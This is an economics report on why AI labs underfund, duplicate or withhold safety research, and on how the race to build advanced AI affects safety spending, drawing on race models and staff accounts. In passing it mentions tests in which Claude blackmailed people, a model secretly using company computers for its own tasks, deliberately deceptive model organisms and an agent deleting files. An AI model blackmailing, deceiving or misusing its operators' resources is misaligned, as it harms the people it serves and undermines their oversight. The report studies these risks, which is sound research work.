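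The direct evidence of neglect is weaker than the theoretical case for it. Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more of it, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but the survey measured what researchers want, not what labs spend. Trout works for a company that insures against AI risks and favours making such insurance compulsory, although the company did not fund the research.

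### Safety that customers will pay for

The incentives are much better for everyday failures. In Tsoy's analysis, businesses that pay for access to a provider's AI model can add their own safety training. They invest heavily in it because a business whose chatbot causes fewer costly accidents can take customers from its rivals.

The provider keeps only part of the benefit of its own safety work, which can lead to duplication. Suppose 20 businesses use the model and each unit of training data costs 1, whoever collects it. The provider's data suits each business less well than the business's own, so 25 of the provider's units are only as useful to a business as 5 of its own, and 100 are only as useful as 10. Tsoy's formula expresses this by taking the square root of the number of units the provider collects.

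If the provider could keep all of the benefit, it would collect 100 units. If it can negotiate a fee equal to only half the benefit, it collects 25, and each business makes up the difference by collecting 5 more units itself. Together the businesses spend 100 to replace the 75 units that the provider did not collect, and their chatbots end up no safer than they would have been.

This happens as long as the businesses do some safety work of their own. If they do none, they don't make up the provider's shortfall, and their chatbots can be less safe as a result. Tsoy assumes that extra safety work never makes a model less useful, which helps explain why the businesses are so willing to invest.

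### Labs that pay for it anyway

The counterargument is that labs do not only maximise profit, and founders and staff who worry about disasters have real power at some of them. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that its founders will largely control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so outside investors could not easily stop them from funding unprofitable research.

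Anthropic has also accepted commercial costs for its principles. It refused to give the US government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute might also put off other customers. This was a decision about how to sell a product, so it is only indirect evidence about research budgets. Mowshowitz, however, complains that the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

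The labs' research output is some evidence in their favor. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability accounted for about 18% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 13% of the universities'. Much of that work also improves products, but this overlap can itself help safety. Customers want AI systems that are honest and follow instructions, and research on those problems may prevent some disasters as a by-product. The work on model organisms is better evidence of concern for the public, since customers have no use for a model built to deceive.

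The earlier example project costs 10 and is worth 50 to society, of which the lab receives 1 and everyone else receives 49. The lab will pay for it if it values a dollar of benefit to others at about 18 cents or more, since 1 + 0.184 × 49 is about 10. A moderately public-spirited lab would therefore fund work this valuable.

It would not fund everything worth doing. If the project were worth only 12 to society and the lab still received 2% of that, the lab would have to value other people's losses at 83 cents on the dollar. Well-meaning labs are thus most likely to fund the outstanding projects and leave many ordinary ones undone. They may also duplicate work, because labs that cannot see one another's plans may all choose the same outstanding project.

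## What labs gain and lose by sharing safety results

Paying for research and publishing it are separate decisions. Once a lab has a safety result, sharing it with rivals costs almost nothing, but the lab may then lose business to them.

### Cheaper progress, weaker incentives

In "Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance" (1984), the economist Michael Spence modeled research that leaks between competing firms. Each firm benefits from all of its own research and from a fraction θ of every rival's. If *N* firms each do an amount *m*, each makes as much progress as if it had done *m*(1 + θ(*N* − 1)) alone.

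Suppose four labs each need 100 units of progress. If nothing leaks, each lab does all 100 units itself, for a total of 400. If half of each lab's work leaks to the others, each does 40 units, for a total of 160. If everything leaks, each does 25 units, for a total of 100, and no work is duplicated.

Leaks also weaken the incentive to do the work. Suppose there are four labs, and a unit of research costs a lab 4 and wins it customers worth 8, but each rival that makes the same progress takes back 2. If nothing leaks, the research looks profitable, so all four labs do it. Each then loses 6 to its three rivals and ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had done the work. If everything leaks, all three rivals get the same progress from one lab's research, so that lab gains only 8 − 6 = 2 for a cost of 4. No lab does the work, even though one lab could do it for 4 and the four would gain 8 in total.

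Spence proposed subsidising research, which restores the incentive to do it while keeping the savings from spillovers. In this example, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 would persuade one lab to do the work and let the others use it. The total cost would be 4, compared with 16 if all four labs did it in secret.

### Why a lab needs its own researchers

Spence's firms absorb their rivals' knowledge without effort. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms also do research in order to understand other people's. In their model, a firm's useful knowledge is

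*M* + γ(θ*R* + *T*),

where *M* is its own research, *R* is its rivals' research and *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as from universities. The new term is γ, the share of outside knowledge that the firm can use, which rises with its own research.

For example, suppose rivals' safety work, if published, would be worth 60 to a lab that could use all of it. A small safety team can use 20% of it and a large team 80%. The large team costs 30 more, and its own extra discoveries are worth 10. If rivals publish nothing, the lab keeps the small team, because the extra 10 doesn't cover the extra 30. If they publish everything, the large team also gains 36 more from their work than the small team would. Its total extra value is then 46, so it is worth hiring.

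Spillovers can therefore increase research spending, although the usual result is that they reduce it. Cohen and Levinthal also found statistical evidence that the effect of appropriability on research spending depends on how easily firms can learn from others. Some duplication is more useful than it looks, because a team that reproduces a rival's method may be learning how to apply it.

Aghion and Jaravel (2015) point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that spillovers may raise research spending and still leave it below the level that is best for society. They also note, in discussing how poorer countries catch up with richer ones, that countries with very little expertise may gain too little from new outside knowledge to have a reason to invest in learning. A lab with almost no safety staff could be in the same position, however much its rivals publish.

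### Separating useful knowledge from lost business

A rival's research can add to a firm's knowledge but also take away its customers. If economists measure only the combined effect, a large gain and a large loss can look like no effect. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) distinguished the two by measuring how close American firms were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold.

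The basic measure of how close two firms are in technology is 1 if their patents have the same mix of fields and 0 if they have no field in common. A firm with half its patents in chips and half in software has a closeness of 0.71 to a firm with only software patents. If the software firm has built up $10 billion of research, it adds $7.1 billion to the pool of knowledge the other firm can draw on. The same calculation, using sales across industries instead of patents across fields, gives a second pool that measures how much research a firm's competitors have done.

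A boom in one technology could raise every firm's research and profits at once, which could look like a spillover. The researchers therefore used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which altered firms' research spending for reasons unrelated to such booms. They found that the benefits of shared knowledge outweighed the losses to competitors, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it.

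Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They estimated that additional research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm. These figures imply that the firm captures roughly 24% of the return to society, which is between the very different estimates for ordinary inventions at the start of this report. The comparison is rough because part of a firm's return can be business taken from rivals.

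The size of the spillovers is less certain than their direction. When Lucking and colleagues used tax changes to estimate the link between nearby firms' research and a firm's market value, their estimate fell by two-thirds. The estimates come from company accounts and patents, so they leave out benefits such as a lower risk of disaster. For safety research that reduces a shared risk, the gap between private and social returns is probably much wider.

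Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also found that smaller firms' research brought lower returns to society because those firms tended to work in technological niches. Safety research could vary in the same way, since rivals would gain much less from a method that works only on one lab's unusual model than from one that works on any language model.

### What secrecy costs

For the four labs in the race model, each with an arrival rate of 0.25 per year, the first success takes one year on average. If the winner publishes, all four labs then have the solution. If nobody shares, the other three keep working, and the expected time until the last one finishes is

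1/(4*h*) + 1/(3*h*) + 1/(2*h*) + 1/*h* = 1 + 1.33 + 2 + 4 = 8.3 years.

| When each finder publishes | Average time until all four have the result | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 year | 4 lab-years |
| After six months | 1.5 years | 5.4 lab-years |
| Never | 8.3 years | 16 lab-years |

The same delays leave labs exposed to the danger the result would prevent. If each lab without the solution has a 1% chance per year of a serious accident, the expected number of accidents before every lab has the solution is 0.04 with immediate publication and 0.16 with permanent secrecy.

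These figures assume that sharing doesn't change how hard labs work, which Spence doubted. If the prospect of sharing halved each lab's effort, the first success would take two years instead of one. But all four labs would then have the result, whereas under secrecy the last lab would take 8.3 years to get it. Effort would have to fall by 88% before sharing took that long. Secrecy is therefore much easier to defend if only the most advanced lab needs the result soon than if an accident at any lab could be a disaster.

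Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to choose what to work on. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a forum post about unpublished work at frontier labs, warns that outsiders may repeat a lab's hidden work or neglect an obvious problem because they assume the labs are already solving it. Repeating hidden work can still be useful if outsiders publish their results. If a university team with the same arrival rate as each of the four secretive labs also worked on the problem and published its solution, the average time until all four labs had the result would fall from 8.3 years to 3.2.

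### When a lab gains by publishing

An accident at one lab can hurt all the others. If one company's chatbot cannot solve a client's problem, a competitor can easily show that its own can. But if the chatbot blackmails the client, a competitor may struggle to prove that its own never would, because such failures are rare. The client may give up on AI altogether, and governments may restrict every lab.

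Suppose an accident at any of four labs would cost each of them $300 million, and one lab finds a fix that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point at each lab that uses it. Giving the fix to the three other labs saves the finder, on average, 3 × 0.01 × $300 million = $9 million a year. The lab should publish if being the only one with the fix would earn it less than $9 million a year.

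Publishing does not solve underfunding, though. Once all four labs use the fix, they save $48 million a year together, but the lab that found it saves only $12 million of that, so it still has too little incentive to look for such fixes.

A lab has a weaker case for publishing a safety method when customers can notice the difference it makes. Someone can ask two chatbots the same medical question and find that one refuses for no good reason. Well-judged refusals help sell a product much as better answers do, so a lab has a reason to keep the method to itself. If exclusive use were worth $20 million a year in the example, publishing would cost the lab $11 million.

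Customers have much less reason to reward a lab for lowering the risk of a global catastrophe, since they face that risk whichever lab they buy from. A reader made this point in reply to the closed-door post, arguing that labs would compete mainly on everyday safety. The post's author replied that everyday safety and catastrophe prevention overlap. For example, a model that secretly uses a company's computers for its own tasks wastes the company's money and might also be dangerous on a larger scale.

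*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests further reasons for a lab to hold back a solution. It might want a head start if the law later requires such safeguards, or it might wait until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. By waiting, the lab risks a rival publishing the same result first. A lab might also hide a method that works but costs too much to use, so that nobody can ask why its own products lack it.

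Labs may be even more reluctant to reveal a problem they have not solved. Another reader complained that newspapers vilified Anthropic's model Claude after the company published tests in which Claude blackmailed people. A company that looks for a failure and reports it can get more bad press than one that never looked. Yet its rivals may need the warning most, because their models could have the same fault.

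### Results that raise capability or help attackers

Some safety results also make AI systems more capable. A study of a model's internal workings could show how to make it run faster, and methods for supervising models on tasks people cannot easily judge could help train more capable ones. Publishing such work may help competitors without making their systems safer, because they can adopt the parts that improve performance and ignore the rest.

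A lab may have both public-spirited and commercial reasons to keep a safety result secret. How it uses the result is some evidence of which reason matters more. If the lab withholds a method because sharing it could speed up dangerous progress, but uses the method to build its own next model, it has prevented only its competitors' share of that progress.

Publishing details of how to break a model's safeguards could help criminals before the developer has a fix. Labs can instead tell the affected company privately, or announce the weakness without the method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries. If labs kept the weakness completely secret, other defenders wouldn't know they had anything to fix.

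A more speculative worry is that models learn from the published research. The AI researcher Alex Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave. Turner doubts that researchers could make much difference by censoring themselves, because models are trained on so much other text. He suggests filtering the training data instead, which would let people keep reading the research.

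### What staff say about the labs

Outsiders cannot count papers that labs never release, so the evidence on secrecy is mostly anecdotal. The closed-door post draws on public comments and the accounts of a few current and former employees. It states with confidence that the labs keep some safety research internal, but its explanation of why is much more tentative.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of this work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to extreme risks. Both could be right, because they were describing different kinds of work. That would fit the theory that labs are more open with research on shared risks than with research on product safety, but two people's impressions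 are weak evidence.

Other accounts from OpenAI conflict more directly. Steven Adler, a former employee, reported pushback on several projects that would have drawn attention to extreme risks. Gao had felt no such pressure but acknowledged that colleagues might. A former policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. A former member of the team working on superhuman AI said the team had mostly been free to publish, and that breakthroughs also spread informally between labs.

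Two Anthropic researchers described a fairly open publication policy. One said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said in 2025 that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the work of writing it up. Practical reasons like this may account for most unpublished research. A small engineering improvement can help a lab's own model but not seem worth a paper, and a team rushing to finish the next release has little time to write one.

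The reports about Google DeepMind concern its research in general. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in an April 2025 report on stricter publication rules there. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as describing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication.

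DeepMind's embargo could affect safety papers, although it was not specifically for them. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse. It had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, they said, which outsiders might have wanted to check.

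In the four-lab example, a six-month embargo wastes only 12% as much research effort as permanent secrecy. If research becomes ten times faster, the figure rises to 71%, because most rivals will have solved the problem themselves before the embargo ends. As AI speeds up research, a fixed delay can therefore become almost as wasteful as permanent secrecy.

Labs have continued to publish important safety work since these reports. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its change of direction in December 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic released detailed studies of AI agents doing alignment research, including the agents' failures. Published papers do not show what share of results the labs keep private.

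### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data private

Self-driving car companies are an example of companies that compete on safety. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of such companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. These records could help every company prepare for rare situations, but companies seldom share more than the law requires.

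The interviews pointed to two obstacles. First, the records are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company builds its machine-learning systems, which makes sharing them contentious even between teams at the same company. Second, the employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their company. Better data-sharing software would not change either incentive.

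One result is duplicated work. An interviewee quoted in the closed-door post described cars around San Francisco collecting "the same data over and over". Sandhaus said in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could* that each company had built its own dataset, and that these had much less in common than the researchers had expected.

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the knowledge that others need for safety from design secrets. Car companies could add dangerous road situations to a shared simulator without revealing how their own cars handle them. Similarly, an AI lab could describe the conditions in which an agent deleted a customer's files, without publishing the agent's code or training data, so that rivals could test their own agents.

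Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because car companies have to convince passengers and regulators that their vehicles are safe before they can sell many rides, so they capture much of the value of their safety work. The study is therefore a better guide to research on product safety than on catastrophic risks, where a lab would lose fewer customers by sharing its results.

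American companies have had to report self-driving car incidents to the federal road-safety agency since 2021, but as of July 2026 the agency's database did not include how far their cars had driven, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Fifty crashes in 10 million miles is ten times the rate of fifty in 100 million. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which has allowed outside researchers to study its safety record, but other companies do not. Reports of AI agents misbehaving are similarly hard to interpret unless labs also disclose how many tasks their agents attempted.

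## How the race to build advanced AI changes spending on safety

Frontier labs also race to build the most capable AI, and the staff and computing power they put into that race cannot go to safety. The race can therefore leave too little for safety work of any kind, even though labs competing for a single safety result put too much effort into that result.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

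The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/*µ*, and taking the win from a rival is worth *se*. The cut costs the team 0.01/*n*, because its own precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance at

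*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

More teams therefore means less safety. A team with four rivals gains as much from cutting corners as a team with one, but it is less likely to be the team whose AI gets built. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
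| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners on safety will help them win. A team that knows its capability is low takes more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the race is close.

There are exceptions to both results. If *e* and *µ* are both 0.5, two teams have a 67% chance of disaster when they know each other's capabilities and a 78% chance when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues also note that extra teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak. In *Competitively irresponsible*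 (Polborn 2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, and further competitors make everyone less reckless.

### When secrecy is safer

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a contest between two states that also involves luck. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

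e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

In this formula, e is the usual mathematical constant, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99% chance if *m* is 50.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart, but both cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when small leads decide the race, and is safer otherwise.

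A lead in a technology race is likely to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and much less so when developers have to search widely for an idea that works. If the next AI models mostly need more computing power, a small lead may settle the race, but if they need a new idea, a lab that is behind could still find it first.

### One budget for speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents one of several new models of the race published that year. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety as it competes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

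When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of being worth 100 to the firm that builds it and a 60% chance of leaving every firm 100 worse off. The builder expects 40 − 60 = −20. Two evenly matched firms each expect 20 − 60 = −40 from racing, since each has only a 50% chance of building it first. But a firm that drops out while its rival continues expects −60. Both therefore race, although both would get 0 if neither did.

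Wioletta Dziuda explains the incentive to race in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026): a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This example assumes that the rival carries on as before. But in the model, when a firm convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down too.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra money on safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A subsidy for AI labs could therefore improve or reduce safety, depending on how many labs there are.

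These conclusions all depend on the assumption that each dollar spent on speed leaves one dollar less for safety. That assumption fits safety testing that delays a release, but it fits training from human feedback poorly, since that work improved both products and safety.

### Knowing when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) leaves out safety work. Two firms develop their technology at the same speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Only further development can cause a disaster, so the danger ends when both firms stop.

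For example, another month of development might carry a 2% chance of disaster but permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. The firm would continue, and would stop when the monthly chance of disaster reached the monthly percentage gain in profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. They also stop no earlier than a firm with no serious rival would.

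This reassuring result depends on firms being able to see what each other is doing and trusting each other to be rational. If news that a firm has stopped travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks its rival is likely to be the kind of firm that never stops, both always race until disaster. Faster news does not always help, because when trust is moderate, it can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

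In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so information can only affect that one choice. Openness is generally more useful to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can respond to a rival's restraint by showing restraint themselves.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

A second model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms pause and start again. It also adds a safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, which rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Disaster can strike only when the leading firm is above the threshold, but it can then strike even during a pause, because the dangerous system already exists.

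Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms develop at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast. If both firms keep to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5% a year without danger. Racing is better for both only if the danger is equivalent to losing less than 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, this threshold falls to 2%, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the pace of safety.

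Of the two strategies, firms will stick only to racing when the danger is low and only to pacing when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may stick to either, and a firm may race merely because it expects its rival to. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone reacts.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about high risk. Both players suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so its size does not affect when they choose to deploy. The two papers differ mainly in what a player can expect from waiting. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so a player that waits only loses the prize to the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can see the pause and pause too.

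### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the race with a model of three labs in a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and labs that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

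Gan defines the hurdle as the amount of danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Waiting a month lowers a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%, with 0.25% coming from discounting and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. But a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three labs would remove by slowing down together. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

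Gan divides the 8.3% into three parts. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, and would do so even if the labs acted as one. Another 0.50 comes from the shared hazard, because each lab counts only a third of the danger when weighing it against discounting. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. If a common rule bound all three labs, none would fall behind by waiting, and the hurdle would be 0.25%.

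These percentages measure cumulative hazard, not probability. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, cutting cumulative hazard by 8.3% lowers that probability to about 73%. Racing labs therefore refuse a one-month delay that would make a catastrophe almost two percentage points less likely.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
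|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same labs with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the contest's 7.5 points to the value that makes labs in the model put half their computing power into research, rather than measuring it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7% and the contest's part to about 1 point.

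The split between the two problems also depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after labs start counting all the danger they cause closes only 39%. The effect of a lab's odds of winning is only 2.5%, but it rises to 7.5% because the lab counts only a third of the danger. It is safer to conclude that the two problems make each other worse than that competition for the prize explains nearly all of the gap.

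Gan fixed safety's share of the labs' budgets at 5% in this model, so racing reduces the time that safety researchers have rather than their budgets. In 18 months, researchers learn enough to cut the danger of the most advanced systems by 79%, and in 69 months by more than 99%.

### What the models leave out about safety research

| Model | What safety work is |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions that each team chooses, at a cost in speed |
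| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The same, for two states |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A share of each firm's limited resources |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Nothing, since firms can only stop |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Progress from outside, at a fixed rate |
| Gan | 5% of each lab's computing power |

None of these versions of safety work includes a lab adopting a rival's safety result or wasting money by repeating it. Everyone benefits from the rising threshold in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but no firm pays for it or can speed it up. Gan includes a case in which labs share all their findings at once, but those findings are about capability. Sharing them slows the labs to the pace of the common rule because no lab can get ahead.

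Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the race model in which the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. The more those precautions matter, the more dangerous the race is, because each side leaves part of the safety work to the other. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), safety information spreads between firms when one of them releases a product. If two firms' systems are similar, one firm's release shows the other whether its own is likely to be safe. Each may then hold back and let the other experiment, or both may rush to be first.

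These models can show how a race affects the amount of safety work, but not how many different results that work produces. Suppose three labs each spend 10 on safety and all do the same research. Together they get 10 worth of results. If a race halves their budgets but they divide the research and share the results, they get 15.

Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of how much labs could gain by pooling their safety research. If three labs pooled research that didn't overlap, each would learn as if it put 15% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, or about 1.37 times as fast. Judging by Gan's results for faster learning, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to about 63%. If all three labs had been doing identical research, pooling it would have no effect.

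That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes every lab's safety share stays at 5%. Labs that can use their rivals' results have less reason to pay for their own. The estimate still suggests that dividing up the work could matter even if nobody slows the race.

### Whether better safety research makes labs go faster

Some people object to safety research because they think that if AI seems safer, labs will speed up and regulators will let them. Economists call this kind of response *risk compensation*, and a common example is that a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

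In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by doing more capability research, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed. But the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction.

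Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. Gan considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. If the accord raised the share of computing power that every lab spends on safety to 25%, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

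In both cases the world ends up safer than before, so the objection is a reason to value safety results less, but not to give up on them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes firms more willing to hold back, since they lose less by waiting for it. Firms that pace themselves speed up as safety improves, but they stay at the threshold and so add no danger. Faster safety progress is not enough on its own, though, because firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance.

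Some compensation is also reasonable. Under Gan's common rule, the labs speed up slightly when safety research improves, but the danger still falls. A regulator who always allows a 4% risk would turn all of a safety improvement into speed. The public would be no safer but would get the benefits of AI sooner.

The objection is much stronger when people overrate a result. Suppose the risk is 4% and rises in proportion to speed, and the regulator believes a new method halves the risk when it cuts it by only a tenth. The regulator lets labs go twice as fast, expecting the risk to stay at 4%, but it rises to 7.2%. A safety method that looks better than it is can therefore do more harm than no method at all, which makes independent checks more valuable.

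Safety work can also remove warning signs. If a fix prevents small, visible accidents but not large ones, governments may feel less pressure to act. Tan's argument implies that losing these warnings would matter little, because a small disaster doesn't reduce the prize for being first. But Tan's players are already committed to racing, and a visible accident might have more effect on a government that has not yet decided what to allow.

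Labs that speed up also leave less time for everyone else's safety research. When the labs in Gan's model raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to just under 17. Every unfinished safety project, including those unrelated to the result that made the labs feel safer, then has about five weeks less to produce something useful.

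## A test for too much or too little research on a safety problem

Duplication leads too many labs to work on a problem, while too few work on it when labs capture only a small share of the value of their research. Economists have compared these two effects for whole economies, and the same comparison can be used to test whether a single safety problem gets too much or too little research.

### Four distortions in one economy

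The growth model Jones and Williams published in 2000 includes four reasons why private research spending might differ from what is best for society. The two that make spending too low are familiar from Arrow: inventors do not collect all the value of a new product, and they earn nothing from the help their discoveries give to later researchers.

The other two make spending too high. One is duplication, which the exponent λ represents, as in the idea production function. The other is creative destruction, in which a new product takes over the sales of an old one. Jones and Williams give the example of a computer that controls a car engine. Some engine parts have to be redesigned to work with it, and the inventor profits from these parts even though they do the same job as before. Inventors also expect to lose their own sales one day, which discourages them, but in the model the profit from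 taking over existing sales has the stronger effect.

Jones and Williams set the model's numbers to match the American economy. In their typical case, the interest rate is 7%, prices are about 30% above cost and a new design lasts ten years before something replaces it. Firms then spend 6.6% of output on research. The best share would be 17.0% if there were no duplication (λ = 1), 11.1% if λ were 0.5 and 6.5% if λ were 0.25.

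They also removed the distortions one at a time. If inventors collected all the value of their products, research spending would rise by 140%, which implies that they now collect about 42% of it. Paying inventors for the help they give later researchers would raise spending by 16% to 36%. Removing the effect of creative destruction would cut spending by 24%, and making firms pay for the duplication they cause would halve it at λ = 0.5.

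The economy therefore spends too little on research unless duplication is extreme and interest rates are very high. Interest rates matter because a high rate reduces what the help to later researchers is worth today. Jones and Williams thought λ was probably at least 0.5, based on cautious estimates of how much research raises productivity.

Other methods also suggest that too little is spent on research. *Measuring The Social Return To R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1998) estimated that the best level of research was at least two to four times the actual level. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) based its estimate on US research spending of about 2.7% of output and growth in income per person of about 1.8% a year. If research causes all of that growth, each dollar spent on research brings more than $10 in benefits on average. This average includes the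 cost of failed and duplicated projects, but the last dollar spent could bring much less.

Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many studies and found an average λ of only about 0.2, which implies heavy duplication, although they found some publication bias. With that value, Jones and Williams's formula gives a best level of research spending of about 5.5% of output, so firms would be spending too much.

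In *Too Much of a Good Thing? The Quantitative Economics of R&D-driven Growth Revisited* (2005), Holger Strulik separated research on new kinds of product from research on improving existing ones. The market put 7.2% of the potential workforce into research, close to the best figure of 6.5%. But 4.9% worked on improvements and 2.2% on new products, when the best split was 3.3% each. The total was nearly right even though too many people worked on improvements and too few on new products.

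Real research spending also seems unevenly spread. Lehr (2026), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, found large and lasting differences in American firms' returns on research, and estimated that the frictions behind them reduced productivity growth by 11% between 1975 and 2014. We therefore can't infer much about any one problem from whether the economy as a whole does too much or too little research.

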